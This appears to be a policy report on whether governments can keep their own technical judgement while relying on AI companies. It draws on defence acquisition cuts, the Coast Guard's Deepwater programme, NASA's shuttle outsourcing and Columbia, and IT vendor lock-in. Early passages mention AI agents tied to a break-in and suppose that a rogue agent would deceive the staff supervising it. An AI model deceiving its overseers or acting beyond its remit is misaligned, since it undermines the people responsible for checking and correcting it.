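Relying on the company's experts means assuming the company will help when its own product has caused the trouble. A full account of the fault might bring lawsuits, drive away customers and reveal trade secrets. The company therefore has reasons to describe the problem narrowly and to restore the service early. It also has reasons to be open, since a second incident would hurt it more than the first, and a company that hopes to keep selling to governments would risk those sales if it were caught lying to one.

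Legal powers help, but an official has to know which records to ask for before ordering a company to hand them over, and no order can make an engineer volunteer a suspicion. Even in normal times, Pahlka says, agencies that are formally entitled to their own data sometimes find that the vendor puts up obstacles, including unbudgeted charges.

A cooperative company may still not know what happened. OpenAI did not at first connect its own agents with the July break-in, and no one could have used emergency powers to get an answer it did not yet have. A company's experts might also be overwhelmed if one fault affects hundreds of customers on the same night, because all of them will call the same team. That team may also depend on the model that has just failed.

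Officials would therefore need a way to check what the company tells them. Evaluators who work inside AI companies but answer to someone else might provide part of that check, but officials would still have to understand what they heard, as CNAS says of shared information generally. Even on the access view, a government needs at least a few people who can tell a good explanation from a convenient one, though it may need far fewer than the erosion argument implies.

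### Six questions that divide the three views

The three views give different answers to the following questions.

1. Does outsourcing damage an institution's judgement? Anyone who warns of erosion has to say yes, and Pahlka would agree. People who would rely on the companies have to show that a government can buy its expertise for decades and still recognise bad advice.

2. Does the experience with contractors carry over to AI? An AI agent might be a better teacher than a contractor, because staff can ask it to explain its work at any hour for almost nothing. It might also be harder to supervise, because it works too fast for anyone to watch and a rogue one would have reason to deceive them.

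3. Do skills really fade? If administrators who only supervise an agent can still run the network after five years, the erosion argument fails at an early step. If they can't, supporters of adoption need to show that the lost skills resemble reading addresses, which an agency can safely give up.

4. Can a government replace its AI supplier? With three usable suppliers, it could suspend one without closing its offices. The threat of leaving would also give a company a reason to cooperate after a failure. With one supplier, the Microsoft Office objection is much harder to answer.

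5. Can AI fill the gap that AI creates? Hugging Face could turn to another developer's model. An agency has no such help if its only AI system is the one that failed, or if the substitute has the same fault.

6. Does lost competence return in time? In the ChinaTalk interview, Pahlka says that the US government has moved into the digital era only in leaps, usually after a crisis. She doubts that the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, would exist if the launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance website had not failed so publicly. Sahoo expects crises to use up the capacity that institutions need for preventing the next one. Even on Pahlka's account, the new experts arrive too late for the crisis that led to their hiring. They would be useful after an AI warning shot only if the larger danger took longer to arrive than they did.

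## What happened when defence agencies outsourced technical judgement

US defence agencies have already tried relying on companies for technical judgement. During the 1990s the Pentagon cut the staff who buy its weapons and supplies by about half. In 2002 the Coast Guard, a military service outside the Pentagon, hired a contractor to design and buy most of a new fleet. In 2007 it took back that role, after the first rebuilt patrol boats proved unfit for sea. None of this involved AI, but it shows how an agency that depends on a supplier handles warnings about that supplier.

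### What a smart buyer does

A smart buyer is an organisation with enough technical skill of its own to specify, judge and reject what it buys. Wong, Horn and colleagues (2000), in *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart*, apply the term to the scientists and engineers in the armed services' own laboratories and engineering centres. These staff help military planners work out what a new system should do, turn the idea into a programme and carry it through. They also need to match industry's engineers on technical questions, which requires the "decision competence" described in the Government Executive essay.

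Wong and colleagues surveyed 55 Army staff whom managers had picked as good smart buyers or as people who knew what the job required. The staff ranked general engineering experience as the most important source of skill, and industry experience as the least important. Education and recent hands-on research ranked in between, and no factor was far ahead. The Army Materiel Command was already outsourcing about two-thirds of its science and technology budget. Wong and colleagues concluded that smart buyers need chances to do research themselves. They warned that if outsourcing went too far, government scientists would merely monitor contractors while "steadily losing the technical capability to perform the work".

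That supports the erosion argument, but it is a forecast based on opinions. Wong and colleagues thought the Pentagon's technical expertise was still sufficient in 2000, after a decade of cuts. The number of Army scientists and engineers had fallen by about 14%, from 16,600 in 1991 to 14,330 at the end of 1998, a much smaller drop than in the acquisition workforce as a whole. Wong and colleagues also noticed that the Army did little to reward people for advising buyers well. None of its 27 research and development awards for 1996 was for such advice.

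### Half the workforce in ten years

The acquisition workforce is much larger and includes contract specialists, auditors and logistics managers as well as engineers. After the Cold War, many in Congress thought it had become too large for the shrinking armed forces. The chairman of a House subcommittee on procurement complained that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers" (Mullins, 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*). Congress ordered cuts in every fiscal year from 1996 to 1999.

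Published figures for the cuts differ because they cover different people and years. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Acquisition Workforce Reduction Trends and Impacts* (2000) counts almost everyone in the Pentagon's acquisition organisations, including clerks and manual workers, but leaves out civilians at maintenance depots. *Acquisition Workforce* (2002), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers only civilians. It must also define acquisition work more narrowly, since the inspector general still counted 190,928 civilians in 1999. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Organizations* gives a much smaller percentage cut because it covers only the cuts under a five-year plan that began in October 1995. Grasso's *Defense Acquisition* (2009) repeats a Pentagon statement about a later period.

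| People covered | Period | Change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in acquisition organisations except depot civilians (inspector general) | End of fiscal 1990 to end of fiscal 1999 | 460,516 to 230,556 | 50% |
| The same organisations with depot civilians (inspector general) | End of fiscal 1990 to end of fiscal 1999 | 592,634 to 303,849 | 49% |
| Civilian acquisition staff, narrower definition (GAO) | 1989 to 1999 | Down to about 124,000 | Almost 50% |
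| Staff under the five-year plan (GAO) | Fiscal 1996 to fiscal 2000, partly a projection | 377,600, less 94,400 | 25% |
| Pentagon statement, definition unclear | 1994 to 2005 | No totals | More than 50% |

The workforce shrank by about half during the 1990s on both the broad and narrow counts. The figure for 1994 to 2005 is less reliable. Grasso cites two reports for it, one published in 1998 and the other covering fiscal years 2003 and 2004, so neither could include the 2005 headcount.

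The workload did not shrink in line with the staff cuts. Between fiscal years 1990 and 1999, the value of Pentagon purchases fell by about 3%, while the number of contract actions above $100,000, which take the most effort, rose by 28%. The Pentagon planned how to reach the totals that Congress demanded but did not link the cuts to the skills it needed. By the inspector general's count, it lost 34% of its engineers and architects and 57% of its quality-assurance staff.

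The inspector general's auditors also interviewed senior staff at 14 acquisition organisations. Nine said they had too few people for tasks such as reviewing contractors' test plans and watching the tests. Seven were paying contractors for technical support that government employees used to provide. One of them put the extra cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per person per year. Another organisation had stopped inspecting every product, and some of its contractors said they then stopped too.

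The auditors did not check these accounts, and managers who have lost staff have a reason to stress the damage. Some of the lost posts probably mattered little, because staff across the Pentagon could now make small purchases by credit card. But a separate audit of service contracts found similar problems. One technical monitor was responsible for 43 contracts worth about $621 million, and another contract had gone six months without a contracting officer.

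The Pentagon was also failing to train successors. Government Executive (2001) described a missile office that had hired nobody in eight years and had no civilian acquisition workers under 30. In 2002, GAO warned that up to half of the remaining civilian staff could retire by 2005. The erosion argument predicts the same shortage of junior staff, but here a limit on hiring caused it.

### Why agencies hired lead systems integrators

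Some agencies responded by hiring a lead systems integrator, a contractor that designs, buys and combines the parts of a large programme on the government's behalf. According to Grasso, they did this largely because they had decided they lacked the expertise to run such programmes themselves. The cuts of the 1990s may explain part of that shortage, but the systems had also become more complicated. Supporters argued that private firms knew more about fast-moving commercial technology and could make the parts work better together.

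An integrator could write the requirements, choose the suppliers, manage the construction and test the results. One firm or partnership therefore made decisions that normally check one another. It might write requirements to suit its own products, or choose its own subsidiary as a supplier. Critics said that integrators were certifying their own work, though a Northrop Grumman executive told Congress that they were not, except on some foreign contracts.

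The government had a contract only with the integrator, so it could not easily see what the subcontractors were doing. Senior officers moved to new posts every three years, which made it harder for them to form an independent view. The government could in theory invite other firms to compete for the integrator's job every few years, but no rival would know the programme nearly as well, and changing firms could disrupt it.

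### Deepwater and the warnings it ignored

Deepwater was the largest purchase in the Coast Guard's history, a plan to replace or modernise more than 90 cutters and 200 aircraft at an estimated cost of $17 billion. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as integrator. The contract ran for five years, with options for another 25.

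GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008) explains that the Coast Guard chose an integrator for Deepwater partly because it lacked the expertise to manage a purchase of that size. The Pentagon's cuts did not directly cause that gap, because the Coast Guard was not part of the Pentagon. Deepwater is therefore better evidence of what happens when an agency without enough judgement tries to buy it than of how an agency loses it.

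The Coast Guard set broad aims, such as stopping illegal immigrants at sea, and ICGS decided which ships and aircraft would meet them. Coast Guard officials said they could not reject any single part of ICGS's proposal because it was priced as a package. Contractors led the joint teams that managed the work, while the Coast Guard's members acted as "customer" representatives.

GAO had called the plan "risky" in May 2001, 13 months before the contract. GAO's *Contract Management* (March 2004) reported that the programme had only 209 of the 264 staff it needed, partly because the Coast Guard had not asked for enough money to hire the rest. It also found that most of the joint teams had spent the first year without the charters that would have given them authority to make decisions.

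The Coast Guard also assessed ICGS leniently. Despite documented problems with cost, schedule and performance, it rated ICGS's first year at 87% and paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million award fee. The rating left out comments from the technical specialist who monitored the design and delivery of ships. Less than two years into the contract, officials were working on a plan in case they had to replace ICGS after five years, but they told GAO that they could not realistically end the contract without revising the entire programme, because ICGS had chosen the ships and aircraft.

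The patrol boats were among the first products. ICGS was supposed to lengthen 49 boats from 110 to 123 feet and give them new electronics. According to Government Executive's *Out of Its Depth*, the plan alarmed Scott Sampson, a naval architect with the Navy, because the Navy had lengthened similar boats and their hulls had buckled. Sampson contacted Debu Ghosh, a naval architect at the Coast Guard, and estimated that the Navy's engineering help would cost about $42,000. Ghosh asked his superiors for it, and they refused.

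Warnings also came from inside the contractor. In 2003 Michael DeKort, Lockheed Martin's project manager for the conversions, learned that the company planned to install radios that were not weatherproof on small open boats. He also found blind spots in the surveillance system. He reported these problems to his superiors without success, and in the autumn of 2006 he posted his complaints on YouTube.

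That November the Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, halted the conversions over operational and safety concerns. The following April he announced that the service would scrap the eight boats already converted. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009), the conversions had cost about $95 million.

The government already had the knowledge it needed about the hulls, and Ghosh recognised its value, but he couldn't approve spending $42,000 on the advice. That advice might not have saved the boats, and it would not have fixed the radios. The Coast Guard also ignored its own engineers when they doubted that the design of its largest new ship, the National Security Cutter, would last as long as required. It later estimated that correcting metal fatigue problems on the first three would add $86 million to their cost. As with the submarine *Seawolf*, hiring more experts would not have helped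 unless managers listened to them.

### Taking the role back

In April 2007 Allen said that the Coast Guard had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work, and that it would take over as integrator. Its own staff began to lead the project teams, and its engineers gained the power to approve and monitor technical standards. For skills it lacked, the Coast Guard turned to the Navy and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets shipbuilding standards. It also held its own competition for a new patrol boat instead of buying one through ICGS.

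Staffing recovered more slowly. In June 2008 GAO found that almost 20% of the Coast Guard's acquisition posts were vacant. In the aviation programme, every analyst who tracked costs worked for a support contractor. By April 2009 the Coast Guard had filled 717 of 855 posts, leaving 16% vacant. About 170 contractor employees also supported the acquisition office, and their number was still rising.

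Even this partial recovery improved the Coast Guard's judgement. The $24.2 billion budget for Deepwater in 2007 was based on what ICGS expected its contracts to cost, and the Coast Guard did not know how ICGS had arrived at some of the figures. Coast Guard managers then made their own estimates, which were about 39%, or $2.7 billion, higher for the ships and aircraft they had reassessed by June 2009. Some of the difference was not ICGS's fault, because labour and materials had become more expensive and the new estimates included items the old ones had left out, such as spare parts and a training simulator.

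The Coast Guard stopped the patrol-boat conversions five and a half years after GAO's first warning, and took back the integrator's role three years after the detailed warning of 2004. Two years after that decision, about one post in six was still vacant. The Coast Guard could survive such a slow response because its old ships were still sailing, although some were more than 40 years old and needed extra money for maintenance.

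The Army had similar trouble with Future Combat Systems, a plan to link many new vehicles and other equipment through a computer network. It hired Boeing and Science Applications International Corporation as integrator, and the programme also ran late and over budget. In 2008 a GAO official told Congress that the Army had given up the choice of suppliers, a key source of leverage, by extending the integrator's role from development into early production. Grasso also reports GAO's concern that the Army would not see the complete system working until very late, when fixing problems could be expensive.

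Two troubled programmes do not prove that integrators cause failure, because agencies hired integrators for some of their hardest projects. But the conflict of interest was serious enough that in 2007 the Pentagon said it would only hire integrators that had no direct financial stake in the systems they were choosing.

### Other explanations for the failures

In 1993, at a dinner later known as the Last Supper, Pentagon leaders told defence executives that budgets would fall and that their companies should consolidate. By the end of the decade, mergers had reduced the industry to five very large firms. Many people blame these mergers for the Pentagon's problems. Mullins argues that the industry would have consolidated anyway, because foreign competition, debt and falling commercial sales had already weakened it in the 1980s. She agrees that the lack of competition is a problem, but thinks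 reforms will keep failing unless the government also has skilled buyers.

One of her examples shows how a buyer can lose the option of going back to its own staff. In 1982 Fort Eustis, a military base in Virginia, contracted out its supply, transport, maintenance and other services to Northrop Worldwide Aircraft Services. The company had bid $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees, but the work cost $600,000 more than the employees would have. By then the base no longer had the staff to compete for the next contract.

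Mullins's argument is historical and does not measure how much of any overrun came from lost expertise. Deepwater is one case in which the rival explanations can be checked. Between 1998 and 2001, three industry teams competed to supply the fleet, so the Coast Guard had a choice at the start. Mergers may have limited the alternatives, but the Coast Guard lost much of the benefit of competition afterwards because the contract let Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman decide whether to hold a competition for each item or supply it themselves.

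Falling budgets explain even less of Deepwater's trouble, because Congress raised its funding from $320 million in fiscal year 2002 to $668 million in fiscal year 2004. The programme still lacked money for the people who were supposed to oversee the spending, though.

Overambition is a more serious rival explanation. The Coast Guard was trying to buy five classes of ship, five classes of aircraft and the systems connecting them as one package, which it had never attempted on this scale. A well-staffed agency might have struggled too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense Acquisition Workforce* (2016) notes that people outside the Pentagon's acquisition workforce write many of the requirements for new weapons, so hiring better acquisition staff may not prevent unrealistic plans.

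But overambition does not explain the patrol boats' problems. Adding 13 feet to a hull was a fairly modest job, and the Navy already knew what could go wrong. The Coast Guard's weak oversight let avoidable mistakes through and left the agency slow to correct them, though it did not cause all of Deepwater's problems.

### The cuts and insourcing orders of 2025

The Pentagon began rebuilding its acquisition workforce in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, the workforce grew by 24% between fiscal year 2008 and the end of 2015, to 156,457 people. From 2001 to 2015, however, inflation-adjusted spending on contracts grew about twice as fast as the workforce.

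A 2024 GAO audit found that contractors led most of the Pentagon's software programmes, which still struggled to hire and keep staff with enough expertise. Tillipman and Schooner (2025) cite the audit in *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce*.

In 2025 the Trump administration made new cuts across the federal government. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, laid off its entire procurement operations office and stopped processing purchases. Tillipman and Schooner compare these cuts with those of the 1990s, which GAO criticised for lacking a clear strategy to avoid harm. The administration was also rewriting the main federal purchasing rules, so the remaining staff had to learn a new system while doing the work of colleagues who had left.

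In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to rely less on integrators and consultants. New IT and professional services contracts worth more than $10 million would need approval from senior officials or a review by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Advisory contracts worth more than $1 million would need the same approval or review, and officials would also have to confirm that the Pentagon's own staff could not do the work.

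The Defense One opinion article *SecDef wants to insource work—but doesn't understand why it was outsourced* supports the aim of cutting wasteful contracts but doubts that the orders will achieve it. Reviewers had only 48 hours to examine each contract. The orders included no serious plan for hiring or training people, and the administration was closing programmes such as the Digital Service that had brought technologists into government. The article points out that the Pentagon relied on these contractors largely because it had already lost much of its own expertise.

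## What happened at the space agencies

Unlike the Coast Guard, NASA began with strong engineers of its own. In the early 1960s Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama built the first Saturn rocket stages in its own workshops before contractors took over production. In the 1990s NASA handed most of the space shuttle's daily operations to one company, and in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven astronauts. Yet it later bought flights to the space station from private companies with much better results.

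### One contract for the shuttle

NASA has always relied on contractors, who did most of the work on the Apollo Moon programme. This already worried some managers. According to a history published by SpaceRef, a space news site, Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's human spaceflight centre in Houston, wrote to headquarters that future programmes called for "greater in-house engineering capability".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's own figures for the people who worked on the shuttle.

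| Year | NASA employees | Contractor employees | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3,781 | 26,310 | 87% |
| 1996 | 2,596 | 21,029 | 89% |
| 1999 | 1,777 | 16,291 | 90% |
| 2002 | 1,718 | 15,744 | 90% |

Contractors already did most of the work in 1993, so their share rose only slightly. The bigger change was that NASA lost more than half of the employees who could check that work. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which prepared the shuttles for launch, their number fell from 1,373 to 615.

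In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early missions, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. It also proposed putting shuttle operations under a single company, since NASA was managing 86 contracts with 56 firms. NASA's independent safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to object. Kennedy had always used two engineering teams, one from the government and one from the contractor, to catch each other's errors. Garcia thought that this expensive arrangement was the main reason for the shuttle's success and that NASA was about to dismantle it.

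In October 1996 NASA signed the Space Flight Operations Contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. NASA awarded the contract without competition. The company took over inspecting and modifying the shuttles, assembling the boosters and attaching the fuel tank. It also planned missions, trained astronauts and flight controllers, and carried out many safety inspections that NASA employees used to do. NASA still owned the shuttles, managed overall safety, audited the contractor and decided when to launch.

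Supporters of the contract had predicted that it would save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, it saved just over $1 billion in its first six years, less than predicted partly because NASA's Alabama centre refused to give up its own shuttle contracts.

By early 2000 NASA's leaders accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far, and they began hiring several hundred people for the human spaceflight centres. A review team had warned that some technical areas were "one-deep", or dependent on a single expert, and wanted NASA to fill the gaps with its own employees. But in 2001 the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, proposed moving another 700 to 900 NASA employees, including astronauts and flight directors, into a private organisation. He disliked the split in responsibilities between NASA and the company, and thought NASA was unlikely ever to take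 back what it had handed over. His reasoning shows how one round of outsourcing can become an argument for the next, although NASA never carried out the plan.

### The foam that hit Columbia

The shuttle's fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and pieces had been breaking off and hitting the shuttle since the first flight in 1981. NASA's design rules forbade this, because the shuttle's heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. Yet foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures existed. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to regard the damage as a routine maintenance issue.

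In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off near the top of the shuttle's fuel tank and dented a cover on one of the booster rockets. It did little harm and served as a warning, three months before Columbia's final launch. NASA had classified every earlier known foam loss from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which required attention before the next launch. This time managers classified it as less serious and set a deadline that fell after the next launch.

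Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same part of the tank hit its left wing. NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but none of the cameras had a clear view of the damage, and one was out of focus. The board thought cuts to the budget and camera staff had weakened NASA's ability to film launches.

Boeing engineers worked through a holiday weekend to estimate the damage with a mathematical tool called Crater. Tests had validated Crater for fragments of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated this piece at 1,200 cubic inches. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from an experienced team in California to its Houston office. The Houston engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large piece, but did not consult the California team.

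Crater predicted that the foam had gone right through the heat-shield tiles. A team of NASA and contractor engineers discounted the result because Crater usually exaggerated the damage from small fragments. Boeing's analysts used a similar tool for the panels along the front edge of the wing, and it also indicated that the foam might have broken through. The team discounted that result too, because the tool's tests had used ice, which is denser than foam. The foam had punched a hole in one of those panels.

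The engineers knew their estimates were uncertain and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers received three separate requests, from the head of the photo analysts, a United Space Alliance manager whose employees were worried, and Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the damage team. The Defense Department began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of them did, and she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

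According to notes the board obtained, Ham also said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. After the accident, the board asked NASA to check this. NASA found that crews working around the clock could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, by 10 February, five days before Columbia's air would have become unsafe to breathe. The rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage in the first week. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing through the hole and the shuttle broke up.

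### Lost expertise or a bad culture?

The board blamed outsourcing and staff cuts, which had stripped NASA of "layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" that once helped it oversee safety. NASA had also cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half as it moved from "oversight", or thorough checking of the contractor's work, to "insight", a more limited view of what the contractor was doing. Warwick, in Flight International, quoted the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, as calling the organisational cause "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", a loss Garcia had predicted eight years earlier.

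Other findings had little to do with technical skill. Managers had decided that the foam was harmless before anyone analysed it, and they expected engineers to prove that Columbia was in danger when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. Some engineers kept quiet because they feared ridicule. NASA was determined to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. The shuttle's annual budget had also fallen, from $4.05 billion in 1993 to $3.27 billion in 2002, before adjusting for inflation.

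The refusal to take pictures fits the cultural explanation better than the loss of expertise. Engineers at both NASA and its contractors knew they needed the pictures and asked for them, much as the Coast Guard's naval architect had asked for the Navy's advice. Lost expertise better explains why the pictures mattered so much. Sharper launch footage, or an analyst who knew Crater's limits, might have given the engineers a case that managers could not dismiss. The two causes are connected, because the staff cuts removed people whose job was to challenge the programme's managers.

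The failed analysis shows a risk of relying on a supplier's experts. Boeing still employed people who understood Crater well, but its reorganisation had separated them from the work. NASA's managers did not notice this or ask how the engineers had reached their conclusion.

The board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which also relies on contractors but had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy programme, the people who set technical requirements do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The director serves for at least eight years, and contractors submit recommendations in writing after independent review. The Navy's record suggests that an agency can use contractors heavily if its own experts keep enough authority and stay long enough to use it. But naval reactors were a more settled technology than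 the shuttle, so the Navy's methods may not account for the whole difference in safety.

### Spy satellites and the Young panel

The agencies that buy American military and spy satellites made a similar change in the 1990s. In 1999 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, chose Boeing to build a new generation of them under the Future Imagery Architecture programme. The losing bidder, Lockheed Martin, had decades of experience with optical spy satellites. Boeing's optical satellites ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, and in 2005 the government cancelled Boeing's work on them.

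Two years earlier, a panel of Pentagon advisers chaired by Thomas Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive, had reviewed how the government bought national security satellites. It judged that the Boeing programme, as it then stood, was underfunded, technically flawed and impossible to carry out. It also found that the government's ability to lead and manage such purchases had seriously eroded. It traced this partly to reforms that gave contractors responsibility for the performance of whole systems, much as the Coast Guard did with its lead systems integrator. Government programme managers had lost authority, and their offices were short of experienced engineers.

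The panel also cited officials who put cost ahead of mission success, companies that bid unrealistically low to win contracts, and users who kept adding requirements. A stronger engineering staff might have spotted an unrealistic bid, but it could not have made Congress or the intelligence agencies pay for a realistic one. The panel's warning came four years into Boeing's work, and the government took two more years to act on it.

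### Buying rides to the space station

Starting in 2006, NASA tried a different way of working with companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It paid them fixed amounts as they reached agreed milestones, and no longer specified the design of every part. The companies owned the spacecraft and put in some of their own money. One of them, SpaceX, delivered its first cargo in 2012. SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, which NASA estimated would have cost about $4 billion under its traditional approach and about $1.7 billion under a more commercial one.

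In 2014 NASA gave SpaceX and Boeing similar contracts to carry astronauts. SpaceX flew its first astronauts in 2020, ending nine years in which NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. This is the best evidence in spaceflight that a government can let companies design and operate its spacecraft and still be able to judge their work.

The programme worked for several reasons. NASA had carried people into space for half a century and knew what to ask for. It wrote the safety requirements, placed its engineers with the companies, and made the final decision on whether a spacecraft was fit to carry a crew. It also shared technology, such as a heat-shield material that SpaceX adapted. And it paid two companies so that the programme could continue if one failed.

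NASA needed this competence in the summer of 2024, when several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing argued that Starliner could bring them home safely. NASA's engineers, who had helped test a thruster on the ground, doubted it. NASA sent Starliner back empty, then brought the astronauts home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, recalled the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision. Starliner landed safely, so Boeing may have been right. But NASA no longer required its engineers to prove that a flight was dangerous, and it had another way to get the crew home.

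An agency with technical insight still has to apply it in the right place. In 2019, software errors stopped Boeing's Starliner from reaching the International Space Station on its first uncrewed test flight. NASA managers later admitted that they had examined SpaceX's unfamiliar methods more closely than those of Boeing, a company they had known for decades.

Starliner's troubles also left SpaceX as the only American company able to take NASA's astronauts to the station. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would begin decommissioning the spacecraft that carried them. He withdrew the threat within hours. NASA could still have judged a fault in that spacecraft as well as before, but it had no American replacement and would have had to turn to Russia again.

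### Cutting staff and bringing work back

About 4,000 of NASA's 17,500 employees left in 2025 through the Trump administration's deferred resignation and early retirement offers, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026). That is 23%, though Payload's *NASA to Grow Civil Servant Workforce Under Isaacman* gives a figure of around 20%. The agency also closed the offices of its chief scientist and chief technologist.

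On 6 February 2026 the new administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered NASA to reverse its dependence on contractors. In his directive, which SpacePolicyOnline published in full, he wrote that outsourcing had "eroded internal capabilities" and was adding more than $1 billion a year in overheads. He gave managers 30 days to list the expertise NASA lacked or had outsourced, and to propose which jobs to bring into the civil service. He blamed part of the problem on "artificial" limits on the number of civil servants, and later told a House hearing, which Medill News Service covered, that NASA centres had assumed such limits for decades.

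The directive also required NASA to demand in its contracts the drawings, software, tools and parts it would need to repair equipment itself. NASA also had to remove clauses that made it send replacement parts to the vendor for inspection, even when NASA had made them because the vendor's own were faulty. Under such a clause, an engineer with the skill to fix a part may not have the right to use it.

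NASA Watch's *Some Thoughts On NASA's New Workforce Directive* (2026) pointed out that NASA had just lost a lot of expertise among its staff and contractors. The agency was therefore trying to rebuild after many of the people who could have trained new recruits had left.

NASA has started moving contractor jobs in house. In May the director of its Goddard centre wrote to staff about doing this at a West Virginia facility that independently checks the agency's software, according to NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026). Later that month NASA (2026) announced a reorganisation with no compulsory layoffs and said it would keep converting contractor jobs "where appropriate", but it did not say how many it had converted so far. According to its page on the effort, NASA will make the change in phases to avoid disrupting current missions.

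In a September message to staff, published in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman described engineers pressing suppliers for late valves and making some components themselves. They were also helping Blue Origin, a rival of SpaceX, rebuild its launch pad and investigate an accident. That work may help keep a second supplier in business, a use of in-house skill that commercial crew lacked. But Isaacman was reporting on his own policy. In *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026), an NPR report, some employees said that month that abrupt relocations had left them without equipment and colleagues they needed to build sophisticated spacecraft.

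## What happened in government IT

A government department can lose the ability to judge its own software without an obvious failure. It still has its legal duties, but the rules it applies to taxpayers or benefit claimants are in code that a contractor wrote and nobody on its staff can read. Burton (2025), in *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform*, blames the habit of treating a computer system as a project that ends. Burton, who monitored IT modernisation at the US tax agency for the Treasury, describes contracts that pay for a few years of development and then for maintenance, as if the system were complete. But laws and technology change, so somebody has to keep deciding what the software should do. If only the contractor understands the system, the department can't specify a change or tell whether the contractor has made it properly.

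### How a supplier becomes hard to replace

Lock-in means that a customer cannot credibly threaten to change supplier because switching would take too much time or money. It can start with the source code. According to Burton, US agencies routinely fail to claim rights to software they are paying for, so the supplier can forbid anyone else to modify it. Some suppliers also design systems that only their own employees can administer. When the contract expires, usually after five to eight years, the supplier can argue that no competitor could take over.

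An agency may own its code and still have nobody who understands it. Agencies' plans for checking contractors' work often cover little besides paperwork. Burton saw one plan, for a key software system, that required only a minimum number of billed hours per month. When an agency's best engineer retires, the supplier may hire that person to work on the same system for more money. One agency did not know how to test network hardware for covert military operations, so it let the vendor write and run the security test, which the product passed.

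These are one official's experiences, but researchers who advised state governments describe similar problems in *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential* (2025). One state agency did not own the data about its advertising campaigns and had to ask its contractor for spreadsheets. The name of one campaign referred to a method of bidding for advertising space, but only one person at the contractor knew that the campaign had used a different method.

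Undocumented rules can do more harm. In 2023 officials discovered an error in the systems that 29 states and Washington, DC used for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The software judged eligibility by household instead of individually, and 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost their insurance. The researchers think such errors last longer because agencies have nobody who can read the code or search their own data. In one state, caseworkers suspected that a recent change had introduced mistakes, but they had only anecdotal evidence, which the vendor dismissed. The researchers later found a widespread pattern that only a bug could explain.

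Contracts can also leave an agency with no alternative in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some states sent out benefit cards weeks late because each had a single supplier that could not print them fast enough. Credit card companies offered to help but couldn't because the systems were closed. Moynihan adds in *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity* that other systems come to depend on the one an agency wants to remove, and that officials learn to feel helpless. Burton saw an extreme form of this in a team whose system had been crashing. When the team explained why it could not change suppliers, it praised the company for staying on the phone all night to fix the system.

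### HealthCare.gov before the launch

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in 36 states could buy health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's main public health insurance programmes, was in charge of building it. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 people for a case study it published in 2016. An earlier HHS OIG review counted 60 contracts with 33 companies. CGI Federal built the core of the system, and QSSI built the login and the hub that checked applicants' details against other agencies' records.

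An adviser had recommended that CMS hire an integrator to make these parts work together, but CMS's technical leaders believed that CMS was already doing this itself. Staff and contractors later said that few people at CMS had the experience to integrate a project of this size, and that its leaders had never clearly defined the integrator's role. When the inspector general's staff asked which division had led the project, they got four different answers. Some people named individual posts that nobody had filled.

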